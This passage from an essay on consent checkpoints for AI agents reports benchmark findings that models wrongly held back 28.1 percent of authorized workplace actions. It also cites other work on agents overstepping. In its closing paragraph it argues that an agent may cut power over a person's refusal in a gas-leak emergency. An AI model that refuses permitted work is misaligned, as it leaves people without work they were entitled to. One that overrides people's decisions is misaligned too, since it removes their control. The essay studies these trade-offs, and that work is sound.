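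Written instructions may also be less effective under pressure. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal assistants on platforms whose interests differed from the user's. A checklist closed only a small part of the gap between the models and a simple rule-based agent. It seems safer to put the steps in software that can block an action, as Ciliberto and his colleagues do. Such software could check that a consent record exists and that the money is in escrow, but it couldn't detect that Tomas was missing from the list.

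Models can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 workplace scenarios, each with a proposed action and the evidence for and against it. The 30 model configurations wrongly held back 28.1 percent of authorized actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0 percent of unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 configurations correctly held the notices back. In a matching scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm the debt and the legal authority for it, but 24 configurations still held it back.

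These results seem to conflict with the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues found, possibly because Serdar and Mertayak asked for a verdict on an action. Pochampally's results suggest that models are more cautious in that setting. The labels are also open to dispute. If the majority view of three other raters is used instead, the share of authorized work wrongly held rises to 41.1 percent.

These tests study permission from the user or the user's organization, so they don't measure the most important part of the procedure, which is whether an agent would find Tomas, ask the bakery's owner and accept her refusal. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that the person who gives permission may not be the one who needs a remedy. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential act, and only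 one clearly described a way to challenge an action. One person coded them all, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish.

### What restraint costs

A job that affects 40 people has to wait for the slowest reply. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They suggest checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the user. The agent could therefore skip step 3 for trivial losses, such as blocking a parking space for a minute, as long as it still counts them towards each person's total. Lindner and colleagues describe earlier work in which an agent chooses the most informative questions to ask a human overseer about what it may change. This could reduce the number of questions, but the overseer's answers wouldn't be the affected people's consent.

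The procedure will also block useful work by mistake. If an agent wrongly held 28.1 percent of authorized jobs worth 5,000 dollars each, the loss would be about 140,000 dollars per 100 authorized jobs. If a person could release each held job the next day at a cost of 200 dollars, the loss would be about 5,600 dollars. The loss therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone can correct the mistakes.

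Better information can also reduce how much helpfulness an agent gives up through restraint. In the shared-software tests by Choudhury and colleagues, agents became both safer and more helpful when they learned which edits had caused failures. Even a plain list of recently edited files, sent after something broke, cut the share of favours that were harmful by about two fifths, and agents did favours in more tasks.

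Step 4 gives people with weak claims a veto, so step 1 should list only losses of things people are entitled to under rules the agent can't rewrite. Holdouts like Dev, whose claims are real but perhaps small, are a harder case. A court or a fair vote may sometimes override them, but the agent shouldn't make that decision itself.

The most serious drawback is the harm that an agent allows by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect strongly penalized agents to stop acting in places where ordinary actions have many side effects. Agents that predict those effects well would be especially prone to this. For example, an agent that foresees that a delivery will slightly delay 1,000 drivers would need to ask all of them for consent. This is another reason to exempt trivial losses.

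The procedure also ignores people who would be harmed only if the agent did nothing. If the building works would replace a leaking gas main and the bakery's owner refuses the power cut, the families at risk from the leak are not on the list, because the agent's act wouldn't make them worse off. The agent should immediately call the gas company or the fire service, which may have legal authority to cut the power without the owner's agreement. If nobody can respond before an explosion is likely, a designer should allow the agent to cut the power despite her refusal, provided that this wouldn't endanger someone like Tomas. The agent must then record that it broke the no-worse-off criterion, and its operator would owe the owner compensation for her full loss.
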